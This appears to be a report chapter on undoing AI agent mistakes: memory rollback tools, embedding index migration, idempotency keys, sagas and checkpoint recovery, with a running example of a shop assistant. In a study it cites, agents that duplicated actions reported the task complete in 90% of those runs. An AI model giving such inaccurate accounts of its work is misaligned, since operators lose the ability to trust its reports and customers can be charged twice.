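Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, avoid tracing derived entries by restoring the entire memory to an earlier version. Their software works with agents built in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit. Each time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem does the following:

1. It adds the change to an event log.
2. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory as a new version.
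3. It stores a short description of what changed, with the time.
4. It marks the new version as the current one, which the agent will read from then on.

A developer who knows the number of an earlier version can restore it directly. A user can instead ask in ordinary language, for example, "Undo what you noted about my wool allergy." ChronoMem then searches the descriptions in two ways, once for matching words and once for similar meaning. It combines a version's positions in the two lists into a score:

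score = 1/(60 + position by words) + 1/(60 + position by meaning).

A version that comes third in both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317. One that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, so the formula favours versions that rank high in both lists. A separate model then reorders the best candidates. ChronoMem restores the top one and removes all later versions from its history.

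Su and colleagues tested this on two collections of long interactions, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. They had the agent read a whole history, then asked it to go back to an earlier point.

| Result of the search | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chose exactly the right version | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Chose one within two versions of it | 31.2% | 58.0% |
| Had the right version among its top five candidates | 38.9% | 60.2% |

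(For MemoryAgentBench, the paper's text gives 39.4% and 65.2% where its table has 33.4% and 60.2%.)

These results are too poor for automatic use. If ChronoMem goes back one version too few, Marta's false note may still be there, and if it goes back ten too many, it discards ten good updates. The software should let the user choose which of a few candidate versions to restore, and it should keep the later versions until somebody has checked the result.

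The test may have been harder than real use in one way, because the researchers didn't allow requests to mention dates. Many people would ask to go back to Sunday evening, and the software could look that up. The test was easier in another way, because real requests are often vaguer. The researchers generated theirs from templates, had a language model reword them, and discarded any that didn't clearly point to one period.

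Su and colleagues also tested whether the agent could answer questions after the rollback as if the later events had never happened. They compared ChronoMem with three methods that leave the memory as it is. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | LoCoMo (overlap with the correct answer) | MemoryAgentBench (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to disregard later information | 2.3% | 0.8% |
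| Give it the full history and tell it to disregard the later part | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Give it only passages that resemble the question | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 53.8% |

The order was the same for two other models. This is good evidence that restoring the memory works better than instructing a small model to ignore part of it. All three models had about 7 or 8 billion weights, though, and larger ones may follow such instructions more reliably. Su and colleagues don't report how well the agents would have done if ChronoMem had always chosen the right version, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors came from restoring the wrong one.

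ChronoMem reverses changes only to the agent's memory. It can't keep two alternative histories and merge them, and the researchers didn't test it with many users writing at once. If the agent uses a separate search index, ChronoMem updates it after restoring the memory, and that update may fail, so an operator should check that the two match. ChronoMem also saves the whole memory at each write, which takes space. If a memory grows evenly to 1 megabyte over 1,000 writes, the snapshots average half a megabyte and total about 500 megabytes.

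Restoring an old snapshot also creates a privacy problem. If another customer asked the shop on Tuesday to delete her personal details, restoring Sunday's snapshot would bring them back. The shop needs a separate list of deletions to reapply after every restoration.

### Rewinding a single session

ADK has a narrower undo function. ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents* gives the example of a user who makes three requests, A, B and C. If the developer rewinds to just before B, the session returns to its state after A. Requests B and C stay in the log, but the system leaves them out of the model's input. This is safer than ChronoMem's approach of removing later versions, because a developer can still find out what happened.

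Rewinding affects only one session. ADK also lets developers store user-level information, which all of a user's sessions share, and rewinding doesn't return this information to its earlier state. If the shop's assistant had stored Marta's supposed allergy there, rewinding Monday's session would remove the conversation from the model's input but leave the allergy stored. Rewinding also happens in several separate steps, so the documentation advises against rewinding a session that is in use.

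Google's commercial service Vertex AI offers a third option. According to Su and colleagues, it keeps earlier revisions of each memory entry, and a developer can restore a revision by its identifier.

| Tool | What it restores | How the user or developer chooses the point | Effect in Marta's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADK rewind | One session | By the identifier of a request | Monday's conversation goes, but anything saved at user level stays |
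| Vertex AI memory revisions | One memory entry | By the identifier of a revision | One entry returns to its earlier wording, but entries derived from it stay |
| ChronoMem | The whole memory | By version number or in ordinary language | All three entries go, along with everything else written since |

None of these tools would remove the false note, repair the summary and keep Tuesday's new address. That still requires links between entries.

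### What the count of 27 works can show

Such tools are rare in published research. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, while 269 dealt with retrieving information. None of the 435 reported how often an agent recovered from corrupted memory, or what resources the recovery took.

Ding and colleagues began with 97 works, mainly recent surveys and closely related research, and added 338 more in fifteen rounds of searching. About half of the additions (171) came from rounds aimed at neglected subjects such as rollback, deletion and permissions. The selection therefore probably makes rollback look more common than it is in the field as a whole.

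The count of 27 is uncertain. A second person classified 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels. At least one of the two people marked 19 of these as involving rollback, but they agreed on only 11. The 27 works also cover several different abilities, such as restoring a stored fact and backing out of a half-finished task, and only some of them concern memory. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would still be less than a third of the number for retrieval.

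Ding and colleagues also read the public documentation of commercial assistants. It often described ways for users to view, edit or delete memories, or to turn memory off, but rarely a way to see which memories had come from which others. This fits the count, although companies may have internal tools that they don't describe. Interest in rollback is also growing. None of the collection's publications from before 2025 had a rollback mechanism, but 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

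### When an old model reads a newer model's notes

If the shop returns to last month's model and keeps this month's memory, the old model will have to work with notes its successor wrote. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this kind of handover in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They gave two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 48 invented histories to remember and 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. Each model wrote notes in ordinary language and filled in fixed-format records, such as "project A – deadline – value". Each then answered questions using its own notes and records, and using the other model's.

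| Model answering the questions | Its own notes | The other model's notes | Its own fixed records | The other model's fixed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen did worse with Llama's, probably because Qwen's notes were better. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary facts, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. Rewriting the notes in the style of the model reading them didn't help, though Goyal and Ray tested this only partially.

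A mismatch between model and notes is therefore not harmful in itself. If a newer model takes better notes, the old model may be better informed when it returns with those notes than it was before the upgrade. The average effect of swapping notes was close to zero because a gain in one direction nearly cancelled a loss in the other, so a team has to test the direction it plans to take. Llama and Qwen are also different product lines, and successive versions of one model might differ less.

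The fixed records transferred almost perfectly, but Goyal and Ray had designed the format to fit the test. Most companies can't foresee every kind of fact they will want to store. The models also searched the records differently from the notes, so the format may not explain the whole advantage.

Tests with larger models also suggest that notes can be shared between models. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that Mistral Large solved 6.4% of a set of tasks without notes and 28.9% with notes by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. Mistral's notes also raised Claude's score from 24.8% to 31.4%, because each model had solved some tasks that the other couldn't.

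But a newer model's notes may leave out things that it does without being told. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and wrote notes on what it had learned. With these notes, a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, more than doubled its success rate. However, GPT-6 Astra always closed the robot's gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so it never wrote this down, and models without that habit didn't learn it from the notes. Similarly, the shop's new model might always check the date of purchase before promising a refund but never mention this in its notes. The old model could then follow those notes and still refund a coat bought three years ago.

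When notes are inadequate, rewriting them rarely helps unless the original conversations still exist. Goyal and Ray tried to rewrite inherited notes so that the model reading them reached 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. They never succeeded using the notes alone. When Qwen could consult the original conversations, it succeeded in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of about $0.76. Llama failed every time because it hit its output length limit before finishing.

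The original conversations can thus serve as an event log for the memory. If the shop has kept them, it can load Sunday's snapshot, correct the misunderstanding about Marta's sister, and have the assistant process the later conversations again. The new notes won't match the old ones word for word, but they don't need to. Rebuilding the notes of 10,000 customers at $0.76 each would cost about $7,600. The shop would have to weigh the benefit of being able to rebuild notes against the privacy risk of storing every conversation.

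### Search indexes from different embedding models

A memory's search index can also come from the wrong version of the embedding model. Embeddings from different models generally can't be compared, but a mismatch may go unnoticed. When Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model from version 1.0 to 1.5, the database accepted a mixture of old and new embeddings without an error, because both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers.

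| Index | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| All entries from version 1.0 | 42.6% |
| Half from each version | 47.5% |
| All entries from version 1.5 | 54.5% |

Converting half of the index gave less than half of the improvement. A team that abandons an upgrade partway through, or rolls one back entry by entry, will have a similarly mixed index until it finishes the upgrade or the rollback.

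Expand, migrate, contract prevents this by keeping the two kinds of embedding apart:

1. The team creates a second, empty index for the new embedding model. From then on, it adds every new memory to both indexes.
2. It processes the older memories with the new model while the old index continues to answer all searches.
3. It directs searches to the new index and compares the results, still adding new memories to both. If the results are worse, it can switch back at once without losing anything.
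4. After a waiting period, it stops updating the old index and deletes it.

If a customer has a memory deleted during this time, the team must remove it from both indexes. The team must also keep access to the old embedding model, which may be a problem if another company provides it. Storage is a smaller concern. For a million memories with 1,024 numbers each, at four bytes per number, the second index needs about 4.1 gigabytes.

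For very large collections, computing the new embeddings takes the most resources, so researchers have looked for ways to keep using the old index. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trained a small program to convert each new-style question embedding into the old style. With this conversion, searches of the old index found 95% to 99% as many of the relevant entries as searches of a fully rebuilt index. This would make rollback simple, since the old index never changes.

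Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, object that the comparison should be with the old model. In one of their examples, the old embedding model places 83.35% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new one 88.05%. The old model therefore already achieves

83.35 ÷ 88.05 = 94.7%

of the new model's performance, and a converter that reached only 94% would be worse than not upgrading at all. The best of the five kinds they tried on this pair reached 64%. In tests on many pairs of models, a converter beat the old model on only one pair, and by a negligible amount. Their objection is convincing, because a team that already has a working index gains nothing from a converter that finds fewer documents.

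They had more success with a method that uses the old index to pick out likely documents and the new model to rank them, computing new embeddings as needed. In the same example, it came within about a quarter of a percentage point of the new model after processing 26.4% of the documents. The team still has to process every document before it can delete the old index. In their version, documents added during the changeover go only into the new index. A team that wants to be able to roll back should add them to the old index as well.

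An index is still the easiest part of a memory to repair, as long as the original text has survived. In Goyal and Ray's tests, recomputing the embeddings restored the expected accuracy in all 96 cases, for about $0.013 each.

### Plain-language notes and database rows

Notes in ordinary language avoid the problem that stopped the shop's old program from reading Tuesday's orders. If a new model starts writing paragraphs instead of single sentences, the old model can usually read them without a migration or a reverse script.

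But an old model may misunderstand a note that it can read easily. Suppose last month's model used "priority customer" for people whose refunds don't need a manager's approval, while this month's model uses it for anyone who has spent more than €1,000. After a rollback, the old model finds the newer model's note "Marta is a priority customer" and starts approving her refunds without a manager. The note is grammatical, the search index works, and no error appears.

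In a database, a programmer would probably have added a column for customers' spending, and a colleague could have noticed the change before its release. A schema doesn't reveal every change in meaning, as with Knight Capital's reused flag, which kept the same format when its meaning changed. But it makes at least some changes visible, whereas an agent can change the meaning of a phrase in its notes without anyone deciding that it should.

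The shop can reduce the risk by storing important facts, such as who may receive a refund without approval, in fixed fields and the rest as free text. It can also label each note with its date, the model and system prompt that produced it, and the notes it relied on. Goyal and Ray similarly recommend recording how a memory was built. An employee would still have to read the notes to discover that the meaning of "priority customer" had changed, but could start with the newer model's notes and then follow the links to any notes based on them.

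## What happens to actions the system has already taken?

Restoring a system's weights, memory or database doesn't reverse what the system has done elsewhere, such as refunding the wrong customer. Engineers can delay an action until they are sure of it, stop a restarted system from repeating it, or offset it with another action. They can't reverse some effects, such as the disclosure of private information.

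### Internal state, unfinished work and outside effects

Ding and colleagues distinguish three operations, although their count of 27 works with a rollback mechanism adds them together.

| What needs undoing | Example from the shop | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | The assistant has saved a false note about a customer | Correct or restore its memory |
| An unfinished workflow | The assistant has booked a courier to collect a returned coat, but the refund has failed | Complete the refund or cancel the courier |
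| An external effect | The assistant has refunded the wrong customer | Ask the customer or the bank to return the money |

The shop controls its own memory, but it needs someone else's cooperation to get the money back. According to Ding and colleagues, ways to undo an external effect are even rarer than the count of 27 suggests.

They recommend linking each action to the records that led to it. Suppose the false note about Marta's wool allergy caused the assistant to cancel her order for a wool coat. The link would let the employee who corrects the note find the cancellation and offer her the coat again, without having to search through everything the assistant has done since Monday.

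### Replaying events through a gateway

A team that uses event sourcing can correct an old event and replay the log, but the program may send its outgoing messages again too. A bank can't tell a replayed payment request from a new one. Fowler recommends passing all communication with other systems through a gateway, a part of the program that checks whether a replay is under way. The order-processing code still sends the gateway a request to charge the card, but during a replay the gateway doesn't pass it on.

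The gateway also saves the responses it receives from other systems and returns them during a replay. Some requests both change something and return a response. Booking a courier, for example, returns a tracking number, so during a replay the gateway has to supply the original number without booking a second courier.

Blocking every message is enough when the team only wants to rebuild the shop's records. But if the team is correcting a mistake that affected customers, the gateway has to work out the difference between what happened and what should have happened. If the faulty program charged a customer €12 for delivery and the corrected one calculates €5, the gateway should refund €7 rather than charge €5 or do nothing.

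### Delaying an action

Fowler also suggests holding outgoing messages until they are needed. If a company sends invoices at the end of the month, it can correct and replay that month's events freely until then.

The shop could similarly hold the assistant's refunds until six each evening. An employee who discovers at noon that the assistant has misunderstood the refund policy can delete that morning's refunds from the queue. This is much easier than recovering money from customers, but customers whose refunds were correct also have to wait longer. The delay helps only if somebody checks the refunds before six. Such a delay suits actions that aren't urgent and mistakes that people notice quickly.

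### Request identifiers

A system may also repeat an action because it received no confirmation that the first attempt worked. Suppose the assistant asks the payment service for a refund and the connection drops. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have paid the refund before its reply was lost. The assistant gets the same error in both cases. If it tries again, the customer may get two refunds, and if it doesn't, the customer may get none.

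The usual remedy is to attach a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again, so the assistant can safely retry.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this protection. They gave agents 12 office tasks, such as renewing a subscription or transferring money, and dropped the confirmation after an action had succeeded. When the software simply retried, it duplicated the action in 53% of trials with two small open-weight models. The rate was 66% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2, both commercial models.

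Adding identifiers to the requests helped only a little at first, because just three of the 12 services checked them. The commercial models recovered correctly in 33% of the trials they could complete without a fault. Once all 12 services checked identifiers, the rate rose to 97%.

An agent can avoid many duplicate actions by checking whether its first attempt worked before it retries. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and e-mail, with instructions to perform each action exactly once. When only the confirmation was lost, the six most capable models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. But when the original request was delayed and took effect later, they duplicated it in 56% of runs.

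Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request might be delayed. Suppose a refund request has either been lost or will arrive in two hours. Until the two hours are up, every check will show no refund either way. An agent that retries during that time will refund the customer twice if the first request was only delayed, and one that never retries will leave the customer unpaid if it was lost.

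Li also measured the cost of waiting before checking, with simulated delays of between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Method | Runs with every action done exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model decide | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait five minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Let the model attach identifiers | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
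| Have the software attach missing identifiers too | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Using identifiers was faster and more reliable than waiting, though the percentages depend on the delays Li chose. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the identifier off its first request or changed it for the retry, such as by appending "-retry1".

When agents had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator and duplicated only 13% of actions, compared with about 30% when they could check but the service had no identifiers. But agents didn't reliably notice their mistakes, and in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The shop should therefore look for double refunds in the payment service's records, since the assistant's reports won't reveal most of them.

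An identifier protects only one request, but many tasks need several requests. Sah and colleagues interrupted four multi-step tasks partway through, and neither plain retries nor identifiers recovered any of them. Checking before retrying recovered 26% of cases, all from a blue-green deployment task in which the software found that the green version was already installed, so the agent only had to redirect the traffic. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked further changes, and the agent had no suitable way to remove it.

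### Sagas and compensating actions

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes an older method for handling unfinished work. A saga is a long task divided into steps, each with a compensating action that offsets it. The system either completes every step or compensates for the ones it has finished, in reverse order.

Suppose a travel agency's system books a flight and a hotel, then charges the customer's card.

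| Action | Result | What the agency owes its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: book the flight for €300 | Succeeds | €300 |
| *T*₂: book the hotel for €200 | Succeeds | €500 |
| *T*₃: charge the card €500 | The bank declines | €500 |
| *C*₂: cancel the hotel for a €40 fee | Succeeds | €340 |
| *C*₁: cancel the flight free of charge | Succeeds | €0 for the flight, €40 for the hotel |

The saga has worked as designed, but the agency has lost €40. Sometimes rolling forward is better. If the customer has another card, the agency can charge that one and keep both bookings. Garcia-Molina and Salem allow for this with save points, from which a saga can resume after a failure. The agency could also check the card before booking anything.

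The system compensates in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the agency had also arranged a taxi to meet the flight, it should cancel the taxi while it still has the flight details.

A compensating action reverses the effect of one transaction without restoring the database to its earlier state. Suppose the flight had 50 reservations, the agency booked a seat, and two other people then booked, bringing the total to 53. Cancelling the agency's seat should leave 52. Restoring the old figure of 50 would drop the other two passengers from the count. Compensation also can't undo what people did because of what they saw in the meantime. Someone who found the flight full before the agency's seat was cancelled may have bought a ticket from another airline.

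Sagas complicate rollback further because undoing one requires code for its compensating actions, whereas a database can undo an ordinary unfinished transaction from its log. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose storing this code in the database in advance. Otherwise, if the agency restored a version of its program from before it sold hotel rooms, that version would lack the code to cancel room bookings.

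### Why a restored agent may pay again

AI agents run into these problems when they resume from a checkpoint, a saved state that may include the agent's conversation and its progress through a task. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves a checkpoint after each step. If a developer resumes from an earlier checkpoint, the agent repeats the model calls and actions that came after it.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe what this can do with a general model. Each part of the agent's system, such as its conversation or its files, changes separately. A checkpoint covers only some of the parts. After a recovery, the whole situation is

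*X* = (*S*, *R*, *W*),

where *S* is the saved state of the parts in the checkpoint, *R* is whatever state the other internal parts happen to be in, and *W* is the outside world as it is now. The three may come from different times.

Suppose the shop's assistant saves a checkpoint at 10:00, just after a manager has approved an €80 refund. It pays the refund at 10:04 and adds a note to the customer's file. It crashes at 10:05, and an employee resumes it from the checkpoint at 10:06.

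| Part | State after recovery | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and plan (*S*) | 10:00 | The manager has approved the refund, and the assistant still has to pay it |
| Customer's file (*R*) | 10:06 | The assistant has paid the refund |
| Payment service (*W*) | 10:06 | The customer has the €80 |

This combination never existed before the crash. If the assistant follows its plan without reading the file, it will pay again, using an approval that the manager gave for a single payment. Restoring the checkpoint causes this mistake even though the checkpoint is accurate and the restore worked correctly.

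The uncovered parts can also be older than the checkpoint. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent checks a settings file and records that it passed. The file is in a temporary workspace, which the system rebuilds from its original template after a crash. The agent then installs the template's settings, which nobody has checked.

The outside world may change for reasons unrelated to the agent, so a restored list of people who may receive confidential documents could include someone who has since left the company. The agent may also lose track of something it created. If it crashes after obtaining a password for a cloud service but before recording it, the resumed agent will request another, and the first will remain valid without anyone managing it.

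After a restart, an ordinary program would usually repeat the same request, but a language model may make a different choice because its output is partly random and the information it receives may have changed. An AI travel agent that had booked Hotel Alfa might then book Hotel Beta, leaving the customer with two rooms. A gateway that returns recorded answers to repeated requests wouldn't prevent the second booking, because it has no recorded answer to the new request. An identifier calculated from the request's details wouldn't prevent it either, because a different hotel produces a different identifier.

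Li suggests giving each intended action a fixed identifier that the model can't change. The travel agency could assign one to "the hotel for this trip". Some services reject a repeated identifier if the details have changed, and if both hotels took bookings through one such service, it would refuse the second room. But if the hotels use separate services, neither service will detect the conflict.

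An operator can reduce the risk by keeping a record of external actions that isn't rolled back when the checkpoint is restored. Before the agent resumes, the software should compare this record with the restored plan and mark completed actions as done. It should also check with the payment service, in case the system crashed after making a payment but before recording it. Each approval should name the exact action, so that the agent can't use approval for one refund to issue another.

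Wu and colleagues tested five agent systems on 347 benchmark tasks and found that recovery failures were common. The types of failure varied with what each system saved. Saving more of the agent's files and running programs avoids some mismatches, but the system still can't save and restore the payment service.

### Systems that give agents undo

There is demand for better tools. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action.

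*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with delay. The software sits between the agent and its tools, and a developer specifies what kind of action each tool performs.

| Kind of action | Example | While the task is running | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Reserving a hotel room | Atomix performs it at once | Atomix cancels it |
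| Easy to hold back | Writing a local file | Atomix holds the change | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Sending an e-mail | Atomix holds the e-mail and tells the agent that it is queued | Atomix discards the e-mail |

In a test of Atomix, GPT-4.1 attempted 30 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, including at a retailer. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a deliberately introduced fault. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished work behind. Restoring a checkpoint and continuing from there did about as well, at 53%, or one task fewer. Six other methods, including sagas alone, scored between 0% and 7%.

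Atomix held back unwanted e-mails much better than checkpoints did. In 500 trials where a task failed and its e-mail should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. The checkpoint method sent 200 and sagas alone sent 400, because a saga can't recall a message. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more programming for each tool. Atomix still sent every e-mail it should have.

These results depend on the developer's labels. When the researchers deliberately labelled e-mail as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500. Atomix also can't control actions that an agent takes without going through it. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, such as an e-mail and a bank transfer, the first may succeed and the second fail.

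A more important limit for rollback is that Atomix normally releases everything once the task has succeeded. Developers can add a final check, but Atomix has no built-in check for whether an action was wise. If the assistant refunds the wrong customer and the task otherwise runs normally, the refund goes through. Atomix therefore protects well against a crash in the middle of a task but helps little with a bad decision that somebody discovers the next day.

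Other systems concentrate on compensation. Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents, and saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so that the system can work out how to reverse it. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating action, and the model may get it wrong. Their software first looks for a compensating action that the tool's maker or the developer has specified, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and uses a model only if it finds none. After a failure, it retries the action, then looks for an alternative, and finally reverses the completed steps. On complex problems, recovery methods run by a language model used 1.5 to 8 or more times as much time and text as RAC.

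If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This assumption is harmless for a tool that looks up flight times but wrong for one that sends e-mails. RAC could report that it had reversed a task even though the customer had already received a confirmation. It would be safer to treat any tool without a known compensating action as irreversible and ask a person before using it.

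### Effects that no method reverses

Money is among the easier things to return, but returning it doesn't undo every effect of the original action. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. In the days before the refund arrives, the customer may overdraw their account or miss a rent payment. Knight Capital could offset its unwanted trades only by making more trades, at a heavy loss.

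Other effects can't really be reversed. The shop can ask for a parcel back, but if a mistaken message leads a customer to cancel a holiday, the shop can't undo that decision. If the assistant permanently deletes a supplier's only copy of a file, no compensating action will recreate it.

Disclosed information is especially hard to deal with because it can spread without leaving a trace. Suppose the assistant e-mails Marta's address and order history to another customer. The shop can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but it can't check whether the recipient has remembered or copied the address. If the assistant had disclosed a password, the shop could change it to prevent further use, though it couldn't undo anything a stranger had already read. Marta can't change her address so easily. The shop can realistically protect her address only before the e-mail is sent, by denying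 the assistant access to other customers' details or by having an employee approve any message that contains them.
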